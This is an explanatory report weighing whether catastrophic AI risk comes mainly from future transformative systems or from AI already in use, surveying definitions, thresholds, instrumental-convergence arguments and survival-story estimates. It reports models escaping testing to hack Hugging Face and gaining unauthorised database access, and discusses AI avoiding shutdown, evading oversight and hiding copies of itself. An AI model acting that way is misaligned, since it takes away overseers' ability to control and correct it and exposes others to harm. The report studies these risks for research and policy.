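# Does catastrophic risk from AI come mainly from future transformative systems or from AI already in use?

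## What is being compared?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause, or help to cause, harm on a very large scale, such as a mass-casualty attack, the breakdown of services that millions of people depend on, or human extinction. Researchers who take this risk seriously disagree about where most of it comes from. Some expect nearly all of it to come from future systems powerful enough to remake society. Others think that the AI already in use is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, or that it does slow damage that could end in one. The disagreement matters because funders, researchers and legislators have to decide which systems to watch.

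### The magnitude claim and the visibility claim

Two distinct claims often appear together in this debate. The magnitude claim is that most catastrophic risk from AI comes from transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The visibility claim is that research in universities and private laboratories is less visible than AI applications and more dangerous.

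The magnitude claim and the visibility claim could each be true without the other. If companies reach transformative AI in small steps and release each new system within weeks of finishing it, the magnitude claim could be true, but the visibility claim would be false because anyone with a subscription would see nearly everything the laboratories see. If nobody ever builds transformative AI, but companies keep testing unreleased models that are good at breaking into computers, the magnitude claim would be false and the visibility claim may well be true.

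That second supposition is plausible. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. This did not require a system able to transform society. A far more destructive break-in of the same kind would be a catastrophe that began in a laboratory without transformative AI.

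The episode also shows that the usual question leaves out some systems. Present-day AI here means AI systems released to users and in use as of December 2026. A model still being tested is not present-day AI, but it need not be transformative either. The same is true of a model in internal deployment, meaning it is used only inside the organisation that developed it, and of a 2028 product that outperforms today's but leaves society recognisable. Some of the risk could come from these systems, so showing that present-day AI carries little of it would not be enough to establish the magnitude claim.

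Which kind of AI carries most of the risk also depends on whether we count disasters or deaths. Suppose, purely for illustration, that over the next ten years present-day AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing one disaster that kills 1,000 people, and transformative AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion. Present-day AI then accounts for about 95 per cent of expected disasters, but only 200 expected deaths (the probability times the number killed), compared with 80 million for transformative AI. People who accept the same forecasts can therefore disagree about the magnitude claim. Its defenders usually have expected harm in mind. As Seth Baum (2016), a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes their reasoning, superintelligent computers may be decades or centuries away, but the catastrophe they could cause is so large that precautions should start now.

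### How large a change counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" owes much of its currency to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky gave the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as a rough definition and then added a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions:

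- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives a transition on that scale.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky meant the term "transformative AI" to be broader than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence". AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. A system that enormously sped up a few sciences but performed poorly at everything else could be transformative without being either.

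Readers tend to underestimate how big a change this is. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people took the term to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argue that even electricity falls short of the standard, because it transformed daily life but did not, on its own, alter the nature of civilisation. They suggest that all transformative technologies cause practically irreversible change, which no group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has.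 By that looser test, AI could be transformative on a smaller scale, in one domain such as warfare, but the magnitude claim concerns the larger scale.

Karnofsky's rough definition depends on how AI affects society, which people can confirm only afterwards, while his condition about jobs depends on what AI *could* do. The survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used a similar figure but required that AI actually replace humans in 50 per cent or more of economically useful work. A company might have a system that met Karnofsky's condition years before employers had replaced anybody. During those years the system would be transformative by one definition but not by another, and perhaps only its developers would know that it met the condition.

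### Three thresholds for catastrophe

"Catastrophe" has at least three meanings in this debate, with thresholds that differ by orders of magnitude. The lowest is a legal threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a "frontier model", trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, that does one of the following: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evades the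 control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and nothing about AI itself is a reason to prefer either number.

People who study global catastrophic risk use much higher thresholds than the legal one. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed counting any disaster killing 10 million people or costing $10 trillion. The Global Challenges Foundation requires the death of a tenth of the world's population, which today is about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. This report uses the lower threshold, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, which is still 200,000 times the legal threshold in people and 10,000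 times in money.

An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This threshold has no set number of deaths, and permanence matters as much as the deaths do. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, yet considers such a war unlikely to cause extinction directly. If the survivors rebuilt, the war would fall short of the threshold. A permanent worldwide tyranny could meet it while killing far fewer people.

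The magnitude claim therefore has three versions. Someone could reject it at the legal threshold because they think software already on sale might help kill more than 50 people, yet readily accept it at the existential threshold.

### Routes to catastrophe, and what else has to go wrong

AI could lead to catastrophe in three ways. The first is misuse, where people use AI to do deliberate harm. The second is accident or loss of control, where a system does harm that nobody intended, either through a malfunction or because it pursues aims its operators cannot check. The third is structural change, where the spread of AI shifts incentives, institutions or the balance of power in ways that make a disaster more likely, without any misuse or malfunction.

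California's legislators were thinking of misuse and malfunction. Their definition largely excludes structural change because it requires a single incident. It also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which excludes much military use. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review divides the risks differently, into AI-assisted warfare and escalation, AI that advances sciences such as biology faster than anyone can govern them, and loss of control over AGI. Only loss of control, as the review describes it, requires a system with superhuman abilities. It also has the most direct link to extinction.

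*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) gives a clear example of how structural change might work. AI-enhanced surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but the same tools could give a totalitarian government precise targets for repression. They could also reveal nuclear forces that a state had believed hidden, weakening deterrence that depends on those forces surviving a first strike. None of this requires superintelligence, and much of it could happen with the tools working as designed.

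Liu and colleagues think that researchers have concentrated too much on the thing that strikes and too little on the society it strikes. They borrow a formula from the study of disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is what can do harm, exposure is who or what it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly the harm would affect them. For an AI system that breaks into computers, the hazard is its skill, the exposure is the number of hospitals it can reach through the internet, and the vulnerability depends on whether those hospitals can run on paper for a week. Risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so halving the exposure lowers the risk as much as halving the hazard does, and if any term is zero, the risk is zero. Nobody has units for the vulnerability of a civilisation, so the formula can help us think about risk but not calculate it.

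Even so, it complicates the magnitude claim. Suppose that present-day AI doubles society's vulnerability, say by eroding trust in the authorities who would organise a response, and that a transformative system later supplies the hazard. Removing the earlier damage would halve the resulting risk, while removing the later system would eliminate it. Those shares add up to more than the whole, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the risk between the two. Present-day AI would in this case be a risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely, or the response to it weaker, without being the catastrophe itself. If we counted only the trigger, we would attribute all of the risk to the transformative system.

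### How the two factions formed

Worry about transformative AI is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would design better machines in an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good and other pioneers, including Marvin Minsky, expected human-level machines soon.

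Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the present divide to disappointment that human-level machines had not arrived. Most researchers turned to narrow AI, meaning systems for a single domain, and many came to see talk of human-level machines as a threat to their respectability. A minority kept trying to build such machines.

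Two developments revived the older worry in the 2010s. Deep learning, a method of training large neural networks on data, began to produce striking results, and in 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a philosophical book about how a machine much cleverer than people might escape their control. The AI researcher Andrew Ng soon compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that it was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples included software that rated Black defendants in American courts as more dangerous and so contributed to harsher sentences.

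Later that year, in *MIT Technology Review*, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited survey data showing that experts did not expect superintelligence within 25 years, and concluded that it was not a threat worth attention now. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied there that Bostrom's argument had never assumed that superintelligence was imminent. A danger more than 25 years off can still deserve attention, so the survey data did not refute Bostrom's argument.

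In Baum's terms, which have stuck, presentists hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and futurists hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI. Baum belonged to neither camp and wanted the two to work together. Both positions are about attention, so they differ from the magnitude claim. As Ng's remark shows, someone may grant that transformative AI carries most of the risk and still work on today's systems, on the grounds that nobody can yet do anything useful about future ones. Baum also found that many futurists start from ethics, not from AI. They argue that if all lives count equally, and future people vastly outnumber living ones, then even a small chance of a disaster that ends the human future outweighs almost everything else. This argument supports measuring risk by expected harm over a very long horizon, but it has no bearing on how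 likely the disaster is.

The futurist position has since influenced how the field of AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) collected definitions by researchers and organisations and found that these often restrict the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. They propose including any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as work on bias and privacy, and judging each project on its merits. Even if one rejects their proposal, they are right that the narrower definition settles a question that needs evidence. If "AI safety" means the study of future catastrophes, work on present-day AI will look marginal before anyone has compared the risks.

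### Four dimensions in place of two camps

People usually label the factions "near-term" and "long-term", but these labels combine several distinctions. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates four: capabilities (whether the research concerns current systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (whether it concerns effects on society now or far in the future), certainty (how well people understand the problem), and extremity (how large the harm is). Each is a spectrum, and a problem can be at the "near" end of one and the "far" end of another. Four examples show how much a problem's position can vary across these dimensions.

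| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software with a racial bias | Existing and narrow | Immediate, though injustice can outlast the software | High: journalists documented a case in 2016 | Grave for defendants, below the legal threshold |
| AI surveillance in an authoritarian state | Existing | Decades, perhaps irreversible | Moderate: politics decides more than technology does | Existential, if it made a worldwide tyranny permanent |
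| AI agent that breaks into outside networks | Existing, at the frontier | Immediate | High for small incidents, low for very large ones | Could reach the legal threshold |
| Self-improving system that escapes control | Well beyond present-day AI | Permanent | Low | Existential |

Sentencing software and the self-improving system fit neatly into the two camps, which is probably why each camp cites them. The surveillance example doesn't, because it needs no new capability but its effects could last for generations. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone name it as a change that a well-funded government may already be able to bring about. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that people who equate advanced systems with lasting effects will overlook such cases, and most of their work is on these cases.

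More exactly, the magnitude claim is that two of the four dimensions are correlated, with the most extreme harms associated with the most advanced capabilities. Cases like the one in the surveillance row would count against it. The other two dimensions help explain why the dispute is so heated. Extreme harms tend to be uncertain and well-understood harms tend to be smaller, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension drives much of the disagreement between the camps. The defendants Crawford cited had actually been sentenced, while nobody could point to a victim of superintelligence.

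### The moving boundary

When people in this debate call an issue "long-term", they often mean that it arises only with much more advanced AI. Such AI could come early or late, so the comparison does not depend on dates. In 2016 Karnofsky, who is clearly among the futurists, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10 per cent. That period ends in 2036, and many problems that nobody calls long-term will last beyond then.

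The systems that belong in each category also change. When Baum described the factions in 2018, generality was a mark of the distant kind of AI. Researchers pursuing systems that could work across many domains saw their project as fundamentally different from narrow AI, and most of their colleagues did not join them. Seven years later, California's SB 53 treated generality as an ordinary feature of commercial products. It defines a "foundation model" as one that developers train on broad data, design for general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* called for research that looked 5 to 15 years ahead, and treated fake online personas run on advanced language models as something to prepare for, but anyone can now buy access to such models.

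*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is putting its AI law into practice, reports that risks which were hypothetical have become documented concerns within about a year. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study recommends that California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which is close to what Good described in 1965. Karnofsky's line between present and transformative systems has also become less clear. In 2016 Karnofsky emphasised substantial unaided research because no system at the time could do anything like it, but finding an unknown software flaw is at least a small part of such research.

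As Baum pointed out, what is now long-term AI may one day be near-term AI. If the magnitude claim means only that the next systems will be more dangerous than these, it can never be refuted, because there will always be next systems. If a product on sale in 2031 causes a catastrophe, presentists will say that AI in use caused it, futurists will say that they predicted it in 2016, and both will be right by their own definitions. The claim is testable only if it includes a date. The dated version is that the systems people could use in December 2026 will account for only a minor share of the catastrophic risk from AI, and that systems able to transform society will account for most of it.

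## Why expect most of the risk from more capable systems?

The usual argument for expecting most of the risk from more capable systems has four steps. A more capable system can do more things, including more harmful ones. People find it hard to specify what they want a system to do. Many different goals give a system reasons to gain power and resist correction. And people who lose control of a system more capable than they are may never regain it.

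### From ability to loss of control

The argument that greater ability brings greater risk applies to misuse as well as accidents. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system meant for designing medicines generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. A weaker system would have been less useful for either purpose. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Greater ability plausibly makes all five more feasible. However, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten human survival without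 reaching human-level general ability, let alone superintelligence.

Specifying goals has always been difficult. A company might tell an AI agent to reduce customer complaints, and the agent might make the complaints form harder to find. With ordinary software, somebody notices the mistake and rewrites the instruction. The mistake becomes dangerous only if the system can prevent the rewrite and has a reason to.

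Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same intermediate aims, because those aims help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Commonly listed aims include self-preservation, gaining resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's present goals. For example, an agent with the goal of reducing complaints would fail to achieve it if its operators switched it off or gave it a different goal.

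The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this idea mathematically, in work that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. In one example, the agent can enter a room on the right, enter one on the left, or shut down. The right-hand room leaves it the most power to achieve whatever goals it has, and shutdown leaves it the least. They prove that, averaged over many possible rewards, the best policies tend to avoid shutdown because it closes off every other option.

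In a simplified case, suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about where it ends up. If we draw each state's reward at random from the same distribution, shutdown will be the best state only one time in ten, so nine times in ten the agent does better by staying on.

This arithmetic does not involve harming anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out, they do not argue for this at length. Concluding that an agent that avoids shutdown would disempower humanity also requires assuming that the agent sees doing so as necessary for staying on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions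 to support a prediction of catastrophe.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a different objection, arguing that if an agent's desires are random, they only bias it towards certain choices and guarantee nothing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a goal which takes time to achieve gives an agent a reason to avoid early shutdown whether or not there is any general bias, since being shut down early means achieving less of the goal. That seems right, but the reason may be weak, and the agent may have stronger reasons to accept shutdown.

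Irreversibility separates a loss of control from an expensive accident. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) brought together more than 100 experts to review the evidence. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report links loss of control to three abilities: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting attempts at shutdown. Computer Weekly adds that the experts judged the systems of early 2026 not yet capable of such scenarios. This gives the magnitude claim limited support, since experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is, and some called it implausible.

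Losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argued that killing every human would be harder than people imagine. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control of humanity would not need to act quickly, because it would probably stay in control. This reply assumes the AI already has control, which is the harder part to establish. But it does show that the difficulty of killing everyone quickly is little reassurance if an AI gains control.

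### Four ways to survive

Most arguments of this kind describe a disaster and ask how likely each step is. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the question round. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one premise is false, so they ask how that could happen. They find four main ways, which they call survival stories:

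- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. This definition is close to the existential threshold. Their time frame of a few thousand years considerably affects how hard survival looks.

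One argument against a technical plateau is that AI may come to improve AI. Another is that a catastrophe may not even require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons could be enough. A ban on more capable AI would have to hold everywhere, although each country and company would gain by breaking it. An accident might persuade governments to agree on a ban, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island helped stall construction of American nuclear plants, but no restraint on a technology prompted by an accident has yet lasted a thousand years.

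Alignment requires only that a powerful system have no reason to destroy humanity, which could be true of one interested only in obscure mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last, because companies want systems that work for them and would keep building until they had some. Every method of overseeing these systems also depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up. For example, if the chance of disaster were a constant 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years.

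Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the chance that a technical plateau fails by the chance that a ban fails given that failure, then by the chance that alignment fails given both, and finally by the chance that oversight fails given all three:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails | all the others fail)

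They try several sets of numbers. The table gives the chance that each story succeeds if the ones before it fail, and the resulting chance of destruction.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
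| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the probability of each story, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it takes great confidence to get the risk down to a negligible level, though someone else could take the gap as a reason to ignore the exercise. Even a person who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight together at least 75 per cent to keep the chance of destruction no higher than 5 per cent.

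### How much the figures can bear

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects to the treatment of alignment. Svarc points out that nation-states have conflicting goals and favour some people over others, yet we don't conclude that they will destroy humanity. The instrumental convergence thesis does not establish that conflicting goals lead to destruction, because it does not specify how *much* power an agent will seek. A parent needs some power to look after a child, but more power is not always in the parent's interest. Svarc argues that a prediction of destruction would require showing that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best option is to seek power at humanity's expense.

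In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues concede much of this and say that the force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. But they note that states are deterred by what other states could do to them, and humanity may have nothing comparable to threaten a superintelligence with. They also think that systems would have stronger reasons to seek power if their developers constantly replaced them and frustrated their goals. They never claimed that alignment will almost certainly fail, and they rely on instrumental convergence only to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. That may be enough for the magnitude claim, since a modest chance of catastrophe from transformative AI can still be larger than the chance from present-day AI.

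Multiplying the chances can understate the risk if one safeguard depends on another. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) observes that people would probably use aligned AI to oversee powerful AI, so if alignment fails, one of the best methods of oversight fails with it. Starting from even odds on every story, Grossi cuts the chance of successful oversight from 50 to 25 per cent, which raises the chance of destruction from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent. If a ban was another possible form of oversight, its earlier failure raises the chance of destruction further, to 10.4 per cent.

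Grossi then shows how easily the 6.25 per cent figure can fall. Adding one unknown survival story, also at even odds, lowers it to 3.1 per cent, and adding four lowers it to 0.39 per cent. Because nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, Grossi concludes that we cannot sensibly give a number or even a range.

The philosopher Leonard Dung is more hopeful about the same weakness. He argues that asking how humanity might survive tends to overestimate the risk, because we overlook ways to survive, while asking how it might be destroyed tends to underestimate the risk, because we overlook ways to die. Survival stories therefore give an upper bound, and the two methods together could give a range. Dung suggests one overlooked way to survive, a future with many superhuman systems in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth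 survival story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons to stay away. If the friend does stay away, the real reason is probably on the list. But most of us know from experience why people miss parties, whereas no one has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman machines, so a list of survival stories is more likely to be incomplete.

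A further problem with using the survival stories to support the magnitude claim is that they may help us estimate how large the existential risk from AI is, but we cannot use them to divide that risk between present-day and transformative AI. Cappelen and colleagues define an extremely powerful system as one with the abilities required to threaten humanity's survival, so every system that could destroy humanity counts as extremely powerful, including any already on sale. If relatively weak AI caused extinction over hundreds of years, they would say that there had been no technical plateau, because the systems had turned out to be powerful enough.

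### When the magnitude claim holds

To divide the risk we have to compare the two directly. Let q be the chance that transformative AI arrives in some period, c the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does, and d the chance that present-day AI causes a catastrophe in the same period. If we ignore the overlap, where both happen, transformative AI contributes qc and the magnitude claim holds when qc is greater than d. The transformative share of the risk is:

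qc / (qc + d)

All the numbers in the next table are illustrative. The first two rows use the threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, and the last uses California's legal threshold.

| Case | q | c | d | qc | Transformative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI is quite dangerous | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 83% |
| Transformative AI is less dangerous | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
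| The threshold is lower | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 56% |

If there is an even chance of transformative AI and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from present-day AI, the two risks are equal when c is 2 per cent. A person can therefore think that transformative AI would very probably turn out fine and still accept the magnitude claim. Those who see AI as a normal technology, whose dangers depend mostly on how people use it, can reject the claim by putting c below 2 per cent. Halving q has the same effect as halving c, so someone who thinks transformative AI unlikely and someone who thinks it manageable may attribute the same share of the risk to it.

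The last row understates transformative AI's share of the risk a little. Lowering the threshold makes it easier for every kind of system to cause a catastrophe, so c should rise along with d. If c doubled to 0.2, the share would be 71 per cent. At the existential threshold both should fall, d probably much further. With c at 0.02 and a one-in-10,000 chance that present-day AI causes an existential catastrophe, the share is 99 per cent.

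The calculation also leaves out systems between present-day and transformative AI. If they add a risk of m, transformative AI accounts for most of the total only when qc is greater than d + m. In the table's first row, an m of 0.03 would lower transformative AI's share from 83 to 56 per cent. The omission matters more if progress is more gradual, because there are then more of these systems.

c covers every catastrophe that transformative AI would cause or help to cause, not only those in which a system turns on its makers. A dictator using an obedient system to kill millions would count, so solving alignment would lower c but would not bring it to zero.

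### What future generations add

None of this depends on the futurists' ethical argument about the value of people who do not yet exist. That argument affects how much weight we give to an existential catastrophe, but not q, c or d.

Counting future lives can give extinction far more weight than smaller disasters. Suppose the human future could hold ten trillion more lives. A one-in-100,000 chance of extinction is then an expected loss of 100 million lives, while a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people is an expected loss of 100,000. Someone who counts this way could reject the magnitude claim about probability and still devote nearly all their efforts to preventing extinction.

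*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. If we treat the loss as infinite, even the tiniest probability outweighs everything else and debate ends. The paper also asks why people who take the risk seriously do not demand an end to AI research. Some had demanded at least a pause. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called on laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments" (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*).

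The comparison with Pascal's wager works against arguments that rely on an infinite loss or a tiny probability, but not against someone who puts the chance of destruction at 5 per cent. That person would worry about extinction even if only the eight billion people now alive counted. Concern for future generations does not settle what to do about AI. *ARCHES* notes that safe and powerful AI could help prevent other existential catastrophes, so delaying it might lose future lives as well as save them.

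### Would better human conduct be enough?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct several popular arguments against focusing on existential risk from AI, two of which bear on the size of the risk. According to the argument from human frailty, AI poses an existential risk only in combination with familiar human failings, such as ignorance, recklessness, malice and weak regulation. On this view, reducing those failings would reduce the risk, and we have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

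Swoboda and colleagues doubt that every such risk requires a human failing. Researchers who work separately and each behave sensibly might publish findings that are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to foresee the combination is a frailty, but if every bad outcome of technology counts as frailty, we can't use the premise to decide what to fix. And to find out which failings matter most, we may have to study the scenarios we would neglect if we followed the argument. Swoboda and colleagues add that if superintelligence poses an existential risk, humanity probably has only one chance to respond correctly and couldn't learn from its mistakes as it usually does.

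Even if its premises are true, the argument from frailty does not refute the magnitude claim, because carelessness does more damage with a stronger tool. A reckless operator is more dangerous with a system that can design new pathogens than with a chatbot, so we would expect most of the risk to come from the stronger system even though the operator is equally reckless with both. The argument may well be right about remedies, since better regulation and more careful companies would help with both kinds of system.

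### Could people stop in time?

A stronger objection is that people would have many opportunities, or checkpoints, to stop a superintelligence, even if one is possible and has goals that conflict with ours. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people for energy, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would gain nothing from human extinction until machines could run everything from mining to chip-making, and it could not kill on a large scale without access to weapons. Such automation and access would each take a long time to arrive and would give people a chance to reconsider.

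If the checkpoints worked, they could overturn the magnitude claim. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. In the table's first case, c would fall from 0.1 to 0.0125, and the transformative share would fall from 83 to 38 per cent.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives would offer little protection. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to turn it off. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build it, but that requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. AI developers often fail to predict what a new model will be able to do, and no laboratory adopted the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter. The checkpoints are also not independent,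 because the competition that leads a company to ignore one will probably lead it to ignore the next.

The reply is strongest when the system is a superintelligence. Transformative AI that only sped up a few sciences might be unable to manipulate people well, and would still rely on them to keep the power on. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe could then lower c considerably, if people keep them in place. Cappelen and colleagues warn that keeping them in place will get harder as AI becomes part of the economy and public life. For example, a government may hesitate to switch off a system that runs its ports, even if it could switch off a chatbot with little disruption.

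## Why do others expect the danger to come from how AI is used?

Some researchers think that the danger from AI depends mostly on people's decisions about how to use it, and much less on what the systems are able to do. For example, a government can come to depend on an AI system to run its ports only after someone puts the system in charge of them. The best-known statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to have profound effects over several decades. They argue that people can keep control of AI, as they have of other powerful tools, without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws.

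### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. First, AI systems gain power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, as they become more capable. Then, once the systems have enough power, people lose control of them. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they put their hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can limit how much power a capable system gets.

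An AI system that plans a company's spending better than the finance director still cannot spend anything until somebody gives it access to the accounts. Even then, the company can cap its payments and require a signature for large ones. Engineers already have many such methods. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

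This view is compatible with most of the argument from capability. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that an AI agent may be hard to instruct and that many goals may give it a reason to seek power. They reject the premise that a sufficiently capable system will be able to acquire dangerous amounts of power whether or not people choose to give it any.

Their main reason for rejecting it is that people will have AI too. Modern humans differ little from their distant ancestors in body or brain, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it will be more intelligent than people who use it. They admit that chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. If running a company or a war turns out to be like chess, the person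 will add nothing and the argument won't hold for those tasks. They expect few important tasks to be like that, because fast calculation matters less in most of them.

### Why AI might spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, deciding to adopt a product, and the product's spread through society. Faster research directly speeds up only invention. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for measured productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

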